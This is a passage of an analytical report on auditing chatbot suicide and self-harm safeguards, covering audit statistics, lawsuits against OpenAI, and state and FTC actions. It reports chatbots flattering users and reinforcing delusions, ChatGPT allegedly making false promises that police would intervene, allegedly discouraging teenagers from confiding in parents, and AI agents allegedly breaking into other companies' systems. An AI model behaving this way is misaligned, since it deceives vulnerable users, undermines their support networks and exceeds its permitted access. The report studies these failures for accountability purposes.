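| Confirmed as involving suicide or self-harm | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, with no crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

The researchers raised the threshold for flagging conversations in December because the clinicians had received too many to read in September. They report three failures among 800 flagged conversations, or 0.38%. Because there were so few failures, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.1% to 1.1%.

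The choice of denominator matters even more. Clinicians had found no risk in 264 of the 800 conversations, so Ash could not have failed to respond to a crisis in those. The paper defines its main measure as a share of confirmed cases, which the 800 are not. The same three failures give very different rates:

| Three failures as a share of | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations sampled | 20,000 | 0.015% |
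| Conversations the grader flagged | 800 | 0.38% |
| Flagged conversations, minus those that clinicians judged free of risk | 536 | 0.56% |
| All conversations involving risk, estimated from a random sample | about 200 | about 1.5% |
| Confirmed cases that the classifier had missed | 80 | 3.75% |

The last row best describes how well the model backs up the classifier. The estimate of 200 is the fairest basis for judging Ash as a whole, but it is rough.

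These rates don't include failures in the 19,200 conversations that the grader did not flag. To look for such failures, clinicians read 600 conversations chosen at random from all 20,000, without knowing the grader's or classifier's results. Six involved suicide or self-harm. The grader had flagged all six, and Ash had offered crisis resources in each.

The researchers conclude from this that Ash probably fails in less than 0.5% of all conversations. But 99% of the sample involved no risk, so even a chatbot that never offered anyone a crisis line would have failed in only 1% of these conversations. Ash succeeded in all six cases involving people at risk, but a sample that small is statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 46%.

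The researchers also estimate that the whole sample contained between 3 and 5.5 failures, allowing for cases the grader may have missed. This assumes that Ash does as well in the cases the grader misses as in those it catches. But the grader probably misses the subtlest cases, and Ash may miss those too. One case suggests otherwise, in which a user referred to self-harm through a private code of shapes and colours, and the model recognised it although the classifier did not.

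A better audit would have clinicians read more conversations in which risk is likely but the grader flagged none, such as those that mention hopelessness or a recent loss. The researchers could then weight each group of conversations by its size to estimate the total number of missed cases without reading thousands of harmless chats.

All three known failures concerned self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, Ash calmed the user without mentioning a crisis line, and the user later wrote that the urge had passed. The researchers still counted it as a failure.

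Despite these problems, this is more than the makers of the big general chatbots have published about missed cases in their own users' conversations. But outsiders can't check it because the transcripts are private. Users who agree to share data may also trust Ash more than those who refuse.

### Getting answers without reading the conversations

Consent is more complicated for a chat log than for a survey. A user can agree to share a conversation, but the friends, partners and parents they wrote about have not agreed. Removing names may not be enough, since a long account of someone's life can identify them, especially if newspapers have already reported the story. Moore and colleagues removed identifying details before their analysis and will not release the logs in full. Donors should also be able to withdraw, because they may agree to share a log while still unwell and regret it later.

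One solution is for users to run the test on their own conversations and share only the totals. They could do this with Adler's classifiers or the tool built by Moore and colleagues, which are both openly available. The tool needs to use a model on the user's own computer, because one that relies on a commercial model sends every message to another company.

An outsider could write a question and a grading rule for the company to run on the logs of all its traffic, and the company would release only the counts. To check the company's work, testers could hold 50 conversations, including some that should trigger a safeguard, on their own accounts and ask for the count on those accounts first. If that count is wrong, there is little reason to trust the larger one.

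Counts can still expose people. If one count covers every teenage user in a town and the next leaves out a single person, the difference reveals that person's answer. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each count. At a common setting (Laplace noise with ε = 0.5, where each person can change the count by at most one), the noise shifts the count by no more than about 6 in 95% of cases. That hardly matters for a count of 1,200 missed banners, but a count of 3 could come out as anything from −3 to 9. The method therefore works much better for measuring how often a safeguard runs than for finding its rarest failures.

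Somebody has to read conversations to find those failures. Moore and colleagues propose that companies share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers and health authorities through secure repositories. The records would include borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. Without these, researchers would see only what the company had already recognised as a problem.

Because real counselling conversations must stay private, some researchers have tried to build a substitute they can publish. *GEMCo* (2026) is one such collection. It reports that its role-played clients exaggerated their emotions and tended to begin with surprise, whereas real clients began with sadness. Another part of the collection followed the real pattern closely. Such data can help outsiders build more realistic simulated users, but it can't show whether a company's safeguard worked for any particular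 person.

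## What lawsuits can bring to light

In November 2025 Allan Brooks sued OpenAI, and his lawyers can now ask a court to make the company disclose whether its systems flagged his conversation. Researchers can only request a company's internal records, but someone who sues can demand them in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and answer questions under oath.

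### How much weight each stage can bear

A lawsuit opens with a complaint, in which the plaintiff makes claims, not yet tested, about what happened and which laws the defendant broke. The phrase "upon information and belief" marks what the plaintiff believes but did not witness. The *Complaint* (2026) in Doe v. OpenAI, a suit by a woman who says her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to stalk her, uses the phrase for everything beyond her own acts and experiences.

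If the company asks the judge to dismiss the case, the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would break the law. Garcia v. Character Technologies is a mother's suit over her son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let much of it go ahead, without deciding whether Character.AI's chatbot had harmed him.

| Material | Value as evidence | Who usually sees it |
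|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Allegations, though readers can check any messages it quotes | Everyone |
| Answer | The company's denials and its own version, also untested; it can't easily take back what it admits | Everyone, except sealed parts |
| Documents from discovery | Often the best evidence of what staff knew and when, because they wrote most of it before the dispute | The parties, unless someone files it in court |
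| Sworn testimony | Explains the documents; lying is a crime, but witnesses forget and lawyers prepare them | The parties, until a lawyer uses it in court |
| Expert report | Can test a safeguard against the real logs; each side pays its own expert | The parties, then often the public at trial |
| Verdict | The jury's answer to the legal questions about one plaintiff | Everyone |

Testimony can reveal numbers that outsiders could not find through testing, such as Adam Mosseri's figure for how few Instagram accounts had set certain reminders.

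A verdict is limited evidence of how well a safeguard works. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that negligence and wrongful death claims will depend on causation and the facts of each case. A jury could find that a safeguard failed badly and still decide for the company because it concluded that the person would have died anyway. It could also award damages over one conversation without learning how the safeguard worked for other users.

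### The records worth demanding

| Record | What it would settle | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Test results from before release | Whether the company tested for this danger and what it knew at launch | A missing test may mean that nobody had thought of the danger |
| Launch approvals and written objections | Who accepted which risk, and how long the testers had | People often settle arguments in meetings and leave no record |
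| Classifier logs | Whether the safeguard was running for this user, and what followed a flag | Scores computed later may come from a different classifier |
| Staffing and waiting times for human review | Whether anyone read flagged conversations, and how soon | The number of reviewers means little without the number of flags |
| Experiments on engagement | Whether the company accepted worse protection in return for more use | People may also use a chatbot more because it has improved |

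Some expert testers had doubts about the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users before it launched. If a lawsuit brought out their notes and the messages of the people who read them, outsiders could see whether the testers had expressed vague unease or given a clear warning.

The classifier logs concern a particular user, but the other records describe how the company treated all users. Outsiders could therefore use those records to assess how effective the safeguards are beyond one family's case.

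### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine died on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on August 26. Their *Complaint* accuses the company of selling a defective product, failing to warn users, negligence and unfair business practices. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), it alleges that Altman brought forward the 2024 launch of GPT-4o to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible". The family asked for mandatory age checks, parental controls and automatic termination of conversations about suicide methods.

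The complaint is unusual because it includes classifier scores. According to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, it alleges OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 with over 50% confidence and 23 with over 90%. It also alleges that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times.

If these figures are right, the flags probably did not lead to any action, much as Steven Adler suspected in Brooks's case. Even a cut-off of 90% would have produced 23 flags for one teenager, so a strict threshold wouldn't explain why nobody intervened.

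But the lawyers had these scores before discovery, so it matters how they got them. Courthouse News reports that the complaint cites a score from OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier the company offers to developers, for the last image Adam sent. The score was 0% for self-harm risk, although the complaint says the image showed preparations for his death. If the lawyers ran Adam's messages through that tool after he died, the scores show what OpenAI's technology could detect and what it missed, but not that ChatGPT flagged anything at the time. The complaint says OpenAI's systems tracked the conversations in real time, and the company's logs would show whether they did.

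The family also argues that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, since it already blocks requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The comparison is fair evidence that OpenAI could block a subject, but it is a weaker argument that OpenAI should have done so here, because refusing to reproduce a song does the user little harm, while cutting off a suicidal teenager could do harm. Sending the conversation to a human reviewer, which the complaint also mentions, would not have required cutting the teenager off.

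On October 22, 2025, the family filed a *First Amended Complaint*. According to Ostrovsky (2025), their lawyers said it changed the theory of the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages. Intent is much harder to prove from a chat log than recklessness, so the change makes OpenAI's internal records more important.

The family newly alleges that in May 2024, while cutting short its safety tests, OpenAI made staying in the conversation ChatGPT's main instruction and avoiding encouragement of self-harm a secondary one. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025) reports a further allegation that, two months before Adam's death, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from a list in the Model Spec.

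Readers can check part of this. The May 2024 Model Spec contained both instructions, but the ranking is the family's interpretation. The February 2025 version kept a strict ban on encouraging self-harm, so the subject could disappear from one list while a rule about it remained elsewhere. Whether this amounts to relaxing the safeguard depends on the instructions OpenAI gave the people and programs that trained the model, which aren't in the public archive.

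Adam died 58 days after the February revision, and OpenAI does not always train a model on a rule at the same time as it publishes the rule. So the family would need records showing which versions of GPT-4o Adam used and which rules OpenAI had used to train them.

OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025. The company called Adam's death a tragedy but said that it "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about having suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it.

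His history is relevant to causation. It is no defence of the safeguards, which OpenAI built for people with exactly such a history.

The two sides' counts, 377 flagged messages and 100 referrals, don't contradict each other. If each referral answered a different flagged message, about 277 flagged messages would have received no referral, though some of those flags were probably false alarms. The dates of the referrals would be far more useful than the totals. If most referrals came early and then stopped, that would fit OpenAI's admission that safeguards can weaken in long conversations. An expert with the transcripts could check this in a few days by recording the date of each of the 377 replies and whether it included a referral.

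OpenAI gave the transcripts to the court under seal. *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (OpenAI, 2025) says that the complaint quoted selected parts that needed more context, and that the company wanted to limit how much sensitive evidence it cited in public. By December 17 the family had chosen to keep only some of the transcripts sealed, and OpenAI said it would follow the court's decision, so more of the conversation may become public with the family's agreement.

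No court has yet decided whether OpenAI owed Adam a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused his death, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. The case is now part of a much larger proceeding.

### One judge for 33 lawsuits

California can put similar lawsuits from different counties before one judge in a Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP). The one about ChatGPT, JCCP No. 5431, began with Raine and seven cases that other families and users, including Brooks, filed on November 6, 2025. Five of the eight cases concern people who died, two of them teenagers, and three concern people who survived.

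At a hearing on January 30, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate the cases. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated February 3, lists twelve, because four more plaintiffs had given notice in the meantime. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted thirteen, probably including one that the judge left out because he saw no sign that its lawyers had given proper notice. The Judicial Council then approved an initial batch of ten, according to Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026). Because the count varies by date and source, it helps to give both when quoting a number.

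OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman killed by her son. The order doesn't give their reasons, but delay may have been one. The order paused every case until a new judge took over, and the Raines had sued ten weeks before the other families in the petition. During the pause, no one could file a motion to force the other side to produce documents. Where discovery had already begun, the parties still had to try in good faith to resolve disputes about it.

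Families suing OpenAI can share the work of preparing their cases. Their lawyers told the San Francisco Superior Court that preparing the first eight cases would require depositions (interviews under oath before trial) of at least 20 company staff, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, and would involve terabytes of records. An OpenAI engineer could testify once for all the cases. Few families could afford to question 20 employees on their own.

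The same petition gives Joshua Enneking's age as 32 in one place and 26 in another. More seriously, it says that all eight cases involve "the same version" of ChatGPT. They all concern GPT-4o, but OpenAI changed that model repeatedly under one name. Adam Raine died thirteen days before OpenAI began releasing the flattering update of April 2025, and Enneking died in August, more than three months after OpenAI withdrew it. Test results for the version Enneking used may be weak evidence about the one Adam used, so the lawyers will need to request records for each version.

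According to Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, ChatGPT told Enneking that describing imminent plans for suicide would lead to police involvement. He allegedly spent hours giving it such details, and no one came. The organisation, which represents his mother, says there was no human review system. That goes further than OpenAI's account, in which staff reviewed threats to other people but did not refer self-harm cases to the police. If the transcript contains ChatGPT's promise, the promise was false even by OpenAI's account, like the one ChatGPT made to Brooks.

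The proceeding before Judge Ethan Schulman had grown to 33 lawsuits by December 1, 2026 (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). In one week in October, private plaintiffs brought five new suits against OpenAI and states brought eight (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. OpenAI had introduced many of its current safeguards by then, so this case could reveal more about them than the early cases. The family alleges that ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert emergency services. OpenAI had not generally promised to do either, so its records on age estimation may be more revealing. They could show whether age estimation was running in Lebanon and whether it classified Mathias as an adult.

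A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls it "a software-based service" in its filings. If the court agrees, the families could lose their strict liability claims, which require proof that a product was defective but not that the company was careless. Their negligence claims would remain, and tests and launch decisions are even more relevant to those. OpenAI could therefore still have to hand over most of the same records even if it wins this argument.

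No trial date appears to have been announced by early December 2026.

### A safeguard that came to light in an email

Doe v. OpenAI shows how a lawsuit can reveal a safeguard before discovery begins. The plaintiff, called Jane Doe in court papers, sued on April 9, 2026. She says GPT-4o reinforced her former boyfriend's delusions and wrote dozens of reports presenting her as mentally disturbed, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues.

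She did not have his chat logs, but he had copied her into his emails with OpenAI, and she quotes them. On August 28, 2025, OpenAI told him it was closing his account for activity in a category called "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and OpenAI rejected the appeal the same day. On August 29 it wrote that it had closed the account by mistake and restored his access.

The *Complaint* says in a footnote that OpenAI had never publicly disclosed a classifier of this name, and that the name appears in none of the company's Model Specs, system cards, policies or safety documents. Anyone can check this by searching archived copies of those documents for the name. The email is good evidence that OpenAI had such an enforcement category. An automated classifier likely raised the flag, but this is still an inference, as is the claim that a human reviewer reversed the decision.

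The footnote then argues that such content must be widespread on ChatGPT, or OpenAI would not have built a flag for it. This doesn't follow, because a company has good reason to watch for mass-casualty weapons even if it expects almost no cases.

The safeguard existed and operated on this account, but its effectiveness is harder to judge. The man's files included supposed research on hundreds of millions of unborn babies suffocating every night, which a classifier could have wrongly flagged as weapons work. In that case, whoever restored the account may have been right about the weapons rule but overlooked a user in a severe mental health crisis. The logs would show which messages triggered the flag and whether the reviewer could pass the case to someone who dealt with delusions.

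The complaint's opening pages imply that the reviewer in August could see a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". But the evidence for that title is a screenshot from about September 25, four weeks later, and the complaint elsewhere uses it to argue that the man got worse after OpenAI restored his access. OpenAI has the conversation's creation date, which would show whether the reviewer could have seen it.

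The case also bears on how OpenAI handles reports about its users. On November 13, Doe told OpenAI that the man was stalking her and asked it to ban him. The next day a support worker called her report "extremely serious and troubling", and she says she heard nothing more. Police arrested the man in January 2026 on charges that included communicating bomb threats. OpenAI had said in February, about mental health lawsuits in general, that initial filings often leave out important circumstances and that people should reserve judgment.

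On April 13, four days after Doe sued, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing on May 6, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Courts can act quickly when someone is in danger, but an emergency order like this does not establish what went wrong in August.

### When the user is dead and someone else wants the logs

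Doe depended on emails that her alleged stalker chose to send her. Suzanne Adams's family had a similar problem. On August 5, 2025, her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in Connecticut. He had spent hundreds of hours talking to GPT-4o, which allegedly reinforced his belief that relatives and friends were spying on him and trying to kill him.

First County Bank, as executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI in California state court in December 2025. The estate could quote some of Soelberg's chats because he had posted videos of them. The Associated Press reported that month that the posted chats included no specific conversation about killing his mother or himself. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI had declined to give the estate the full chat history. OpenAI said it would review the filings to understand the details.

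OpenAI's privacy concern was reasonable, since Adams was not the account holder and the logs could contain private information about many other people. But the missing conversations are the ones most likely to show whether a safeguard was triggered in the last days. In the Raine case, OpenAI itself insisted that the court needed the full picture. A judge could address both concerns by letting only the lawyers and their experts read the logs.

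Soelberg's own estate filed a separate suit in federal court on December 29. His representatives may have a stronger claim to his account data, because they legally act in his place, but their interests differ from those of his mother's estate. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* notes that different law firms brought the two cases.

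OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause this second case, arguing that the state proceeding covered the same issues, but he refused on April 13, 2026. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), he reasoned that a claim of failure to warn depends on which risks the company knew about, and that the known risks may differ between self-harm and violence against others. The ruling gives the two estates separate reasons to ask what OpenAI knew, since one needs records about users who became dangerous to other people and the other about users who became dangerous to themselves.

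### Why so little of it reaches the public

Few internal documents from the ChatGPT cases seem to be public so far. The closest are OpenAI's emails in Doe, which came from a user's inbox.

The public sees little of what lawsuits uncover, mainly because of protective orders, which limit who may see material produced in discovery. In a New York copyright case, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give newspaper companies 20 million ChatGPT logs with users' identities removed. In December 2025 she refused to reconsider, holding that the removal of identities and a protective order together dealt with the privacy risk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). If one log in a thousand touched on suicide, the set would contain 20,000 such conversations, far more than any outside researcher has studied. But the newspapers' lawyers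 could generally use them only for the copyright case.

The order weakens companies' privacy argument for refusing access to logs. If a court can arrange safe access to 20 million logs for a dispute about newspaper articles, privacy alone is a poor reason to withhold a carefully chosen sample about self-harm.

Companies can also withhold confidential communications with their lawyers. This privilege protects legal advice but not the underlying facts, so a test result doesn't become secret just because someone emailed it to a lawyer. Courts do reject claims that go too far, as when a judge in the copyright litigation ordered OpenAI's in-house lawyers to share internal communications in November 2025, according to Law360's *Authors Guild et al v. OpenAI Inc. et al*. Trade secrets, such as a classifier's threshold, usually go to the other side's lawyers and experts under tighter limits. The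 experts can use the threshold in their analysis, but it may be blacked out in the documents the public sees.

Documents are more likely to become public once a party relies on them in court. Under California's rules, records filed for a decision on the merits are presumed open, and a judge who seals them has to explain why. The presumption doesn't cover material that the parties only exchange with each other. Journalists and researchers can ask the judge to unseal a filing, and they are more likely to succeed if they request a particular document, such as a table of test results, rather than transcripts.

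A settlement can end a lawsuit before its evidence becomes public. In October 2024, the lawyers in Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in what they describe as the first wrongful death case against an AI company. By November 2025, the same lawyers had six cases against Character.AI in federal courts. In January 2026, the company settled with Garcia and other families before any court had reached the merits. The public has the complaints and the judge's early rulings, but no trial evidence on what Character.AI knew about its safeguards. The families had every right to settle, and a trial would have meant years of delay and public argument about their children. Plaintiffs who want the evidence made public can try to make the publication of certain records a condition of the settlement, although the company will probably want to pay less in return.

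Even a full set of trial records would come from unusual cases, because lawyers choose clients who suffered severe harm and have good evidence. Records about the whole system, such as the number of flags and how many of them staff read, don't have this bias, so they are often more useful to outsiders than another transcript.

Discovery also lets the company request information from the family. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of people who attended Adam's memorial service, along with photographs, videos and eulogies. The family's lawyers called the request "intentional harassment". OpenAI has said that it seeks only information relevant to the case. A company that denies causing a death can reasonably ask about the person's health and earlier troubles, and friends may know things that aren't in the chat logs. The request for eulogies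 is much harder to justify. A family considering a lawsuit to find out what happened should expect to hand over medical records, private messages and the names of friends, possibly long before the company produces any test results.

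## What regulators and attorneys general can demand

Most state attorneys general, who are their states' chief legal officers, can demand a chatbot maker's records before they sue. They can also sue over what the company told the public, without proving that its chatbot hurt any particular person. A family that sues has to disclose details of its private life to the company's lawyers, but an attorney general does not.

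### How a safety statement becomes a legal question

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the US federal ban on deceptive business practices. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and concerns something that could affect their choices. A company can also deceive people by leaving something out.

States have similar laws. Florida's *Complaint* against OpenAI quotes a state supreme court test that covers any statement, omission or practice "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to the consumer's detriment. Florida argues that the law also protects people who use ChatGPT for free, because they provide their data in exchange.

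The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, and it usually wants scientific evidence for claims about health and safety. If a company announces in March that its chatbot recognises users in distress but runs its first test in April, a good result would not give it a basis for the March claim. A regulator will therefore ask which tests the company had on file on the day it made the claim.

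| | Deceiving consumers | Causing a death |
|---|---|---|
| What the plaintiff must prove | A claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable people about something that mattered to them | The company's carelessness or defective product was a cause of this death |
| Most useful evidence | The dated statement, and what the company knew or had tested by then | The person's conversations, medical history and the company's logs |
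| Common defence | The statement was true, or too vague for anyone to rely on | Something else caused the death |

Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to causation in his parents' lawsuit, but they would hardly matter in a case about whether OpenAI misled parents about its parental controls.

A weakness of deception law is that a company can avoid violating it by promising very little. For example, OpenAI says its reminders "may encourage breaks." Attorneys general can instead argue that a practice is unfair, whatever the company said about it. To do that, Florida has to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh, so it still faces some of the difficulty of proving harm.

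### Florida's suit

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. According to Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026), the 83-page filing opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's statement on parental controls, which Florida disputes in a first paragraph that reads only "Not so."

The state makes ten claims against OpenAI, nine of them also against Sam Altman. Only some are about deception. For negligence and defective design, Florida says that OpenAI's conduct caused the harm, so it has to prove causation much as a family would. These are the main statements it calls false and the records that could settle each one:

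| What Florida says OpenAI claimed | Records that would test it |
|---|---|
| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | The protections that applied automatically to teenage accounts on that date, and how often age estimation missed a teenager |
| Safety is a core part of the company's mission | Decisions in which safety staff objected and managers overruled them |
| ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing | A list of the tests before each launch, the time allowed and the results |
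| ChatGPT has human characteristics | Its replies, which anyone can collect, and the rules OpenAI trained it on |

The first claim is probably the most useful to test. "Safe by default" suggests to a parent that the protections work without setup, but OpenAI's parental alerts work only after a family links its accounts. OpenAI could answer that by saying "helps" it promised only some protection, and that its filters for teenagers need no linking. The statement about the company's mission is so general that a court might treat it as ordinary advertising talk.

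Florida alleges that OpenAI cut the safety testing of GPT-4o from months to one week so it could launch a day before Google. If true, this could seriously undermine the claim that the testing was adequate. But the state bases much of the allegation on press reports and former employees, and it will need the test records to prove it.

Florida's evidence is generally weaker than one would expect from an office that can demand documents. The state has direct knowledge only of the public statements, and alleges everything else "upon information and belief". It relies mainly on news articles, academic studies and private lawsuits. Some of the studies cover several chatbots, and Florida quotes combined percentages that don't show how ChatGPT did. It repeats the Raine family's allegations at length but leaves out OpenAI's answer, filed six months earlier.

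The state also says that the free version of ChatGPT has no age "gatekeeping" at all. OpenAI estimates users' ages, which is different from verifying them. If age estimation was running on free accounts in Florida by June 1, the state's claim was wrong. The state's lawyers could have checked this with the dated records that any researcher can use.

Florida wants OpenAI to pay up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, meaning one where the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The total depends on how the court counts violations. Five misleading statements would cost at most $50,000 if each were one violation, but up to $1 billion if the court counted one violation for each of 100,000 users. The state also seeks damages, which Attorney General James Uthmeier said could reach billions of dollars, according to the Miami Herald. It also wants the court to bar OpenAI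 from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and to require parental consent before the company collects data from children under 13.

### What Florida's subpoenas could reveal

Florida prosecutors are separately conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI that began with a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026) reports that they issued subpoenas (legally binding demands for evidence) for OpenAI's policies and internal training materials on users who threaten to harm others or themselves, and for information on how it reports crimes to the police. OpenAI denied responsibility for the shooting, saying ChatGPT had given only factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged illegal activity.

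The training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves could show what OpenAI told its reviewers to do in these cases, when they were supposed to pass a case on, and whether the instructions changed after a death. Prosecutors would also need a sample of flagged cases, with the time and outcome of each review, to learn whether reviewers followed the instructions or had time to.

Florida's civil complaint does not appear to use any of this material. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General, described the criminal investigation as still under way when the state sued. Florida's public records law protects files from a criminal investigation only while the investigation is active. Once it ends, journalists could request OpenAI's training materials, although the company might try to withhold parts of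 them as trade secrets.

### The eight suits of October 14

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts on October 14, 2026, relying mainly on consumer protection laws. Nebraska also used its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026).

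The states mainly accuse OpenAI of misleading people into believing that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing, while undermining safety for profit. They also say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and coached some users to harm themselves or others. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports Arizona's accusation that the chatbot sometimes discouraged teenagers from sharing personal information with parents, authorities or friends. OpenAI's own rules forbid the model to undermine a user's ties to other people, and outsiders can test Arizona's accusation with simulated teenagers.

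*Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa accuses OpenAI of failing to provide proper warnings or restrictions, and cites private suits by parents among its evidence. Readers should trace such claims to their source, because an allegation made by one family and repeated by two states is still a single untested allegation.

Attorneys general can also exaggerate, to a degree that could get a company sued if it did the same in its own favour. West Virginia's attorney general, JB McCuskey, said ChatGPT had "no guardrails for conversations about suicides". But in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, ChatGPT gave a crisis hotline in reply to 77% of prompts about suicide and self-harm. That leaves plenty to criticise, but ChatGPT did have some guardrails.

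*'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the states want penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. They also want to restrict OpenAI's development of AI models that can improve themselves. A good part of these cases is about AI agents that broke into other companies' systems, so the documents disclosed in them may have little to do with users in distress.

OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It said that the service is for people aged 13 and over, that under-18s need a parent's permission, and that outside experts review its policies and the model's behaviour (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). It also said it wanted to work with states on rules for "the entire AI industry — not just one company."

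Outsiders can check some of this reply. OpenAI said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. If 97 out of 100 teenagers spent 10 minutes a day and the other three spent two and a half hours, the average would be about 14 minutes. The average doesn't show how much time the few heavy users spend, and they are the ones the states are worried about.

According to an Associated Press report in Fortune, all the states' allegations may date from before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August. This timing would matter less for penalties than for court orders. If a statement misled parents in March, a better product in August doesn't undo it. But a judge deciding what OpenAI must change will want to know how ChatGPT works now, and the states will need newer tests to show that.

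California also sued in November, accusing OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing AI models that could endanger the public (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

### Letters from attorneys general and orders from the FTC

Attorneys general wrote to the companies long before suing them. In August 2025, 44 of them warned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and eight other companies about chatbots that had sexual conversations with children. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025) cites internal Meta documents that allowed romantic role-play with children. The attorneys general didn't need a subpoena to learn of those rules, because Reuters had published them earlier that month.

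In December, 42 attorneys general sent a second letter, this one about flattery and delusions. Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the recipients. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) quotes their concern about chatbots "validating user's doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive action". OpenAI had used almost the same words to describe its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

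The attorneys general wanted companies to let outside groups test models before release and publish the results without needing the companies' approval. They also asked companies to record harmful replies and notify the users who received them, as companies do after a data breach. They gave the companies until January 16, 2026 to commit to these steps.

A letter can't force a company to comply, but it can matter later in court because a company that received one will struggle to argue that it could not have known about the problem. Iowa signed both letters and then sued OpenAI. Outsiders can ask each recipient for its reply and request the correspondence from the attorneys general under state public records laws.

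On September 11, 2025, the FTC sent compulsory orders to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It issued them under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It asked how the companies test for harm before and after release, how they limit harm to children, how they make money from users' engagement, and what they tell users and parents about the risks.

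These are very close to the questions an outsider would want answered. But the companies must give their answers to the FTC, not the public, and the FTC must protect their trade secrets. It usually publishes a report that combines several companies' answers. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. At that pace, a report on chatbots would appear in the middle of 2029, long after most of the models it described had been retired.

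The orders can be useful sooner if the FTC's findings lead it to investigate one company. Meanwhile, researchers can ask companies the same questions, and a company that has already collected its test results for the FTC can't easily say that producing them would be too much work.

### What the Meta cases brought out

The states' cases against Meta over Facebook and Instagram are the best guide to what attorneys general might find at a chatbot company. After an investigation of nearly two years, 33 states jointly sued Meta in federal court in October 2023. They had obtained internal documents, and a less redacted version of their complaint became public the next month.

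Meta had regularly published very low figures for how much content on its platforms broke its rules. The states argued that these figures gave parents a false picture, because many more users in an internal survey said they had recently come across self-harm, bullying or unwanted sexual advances. Meta replied that the states had relied on selective quotations and hand-picked documents.

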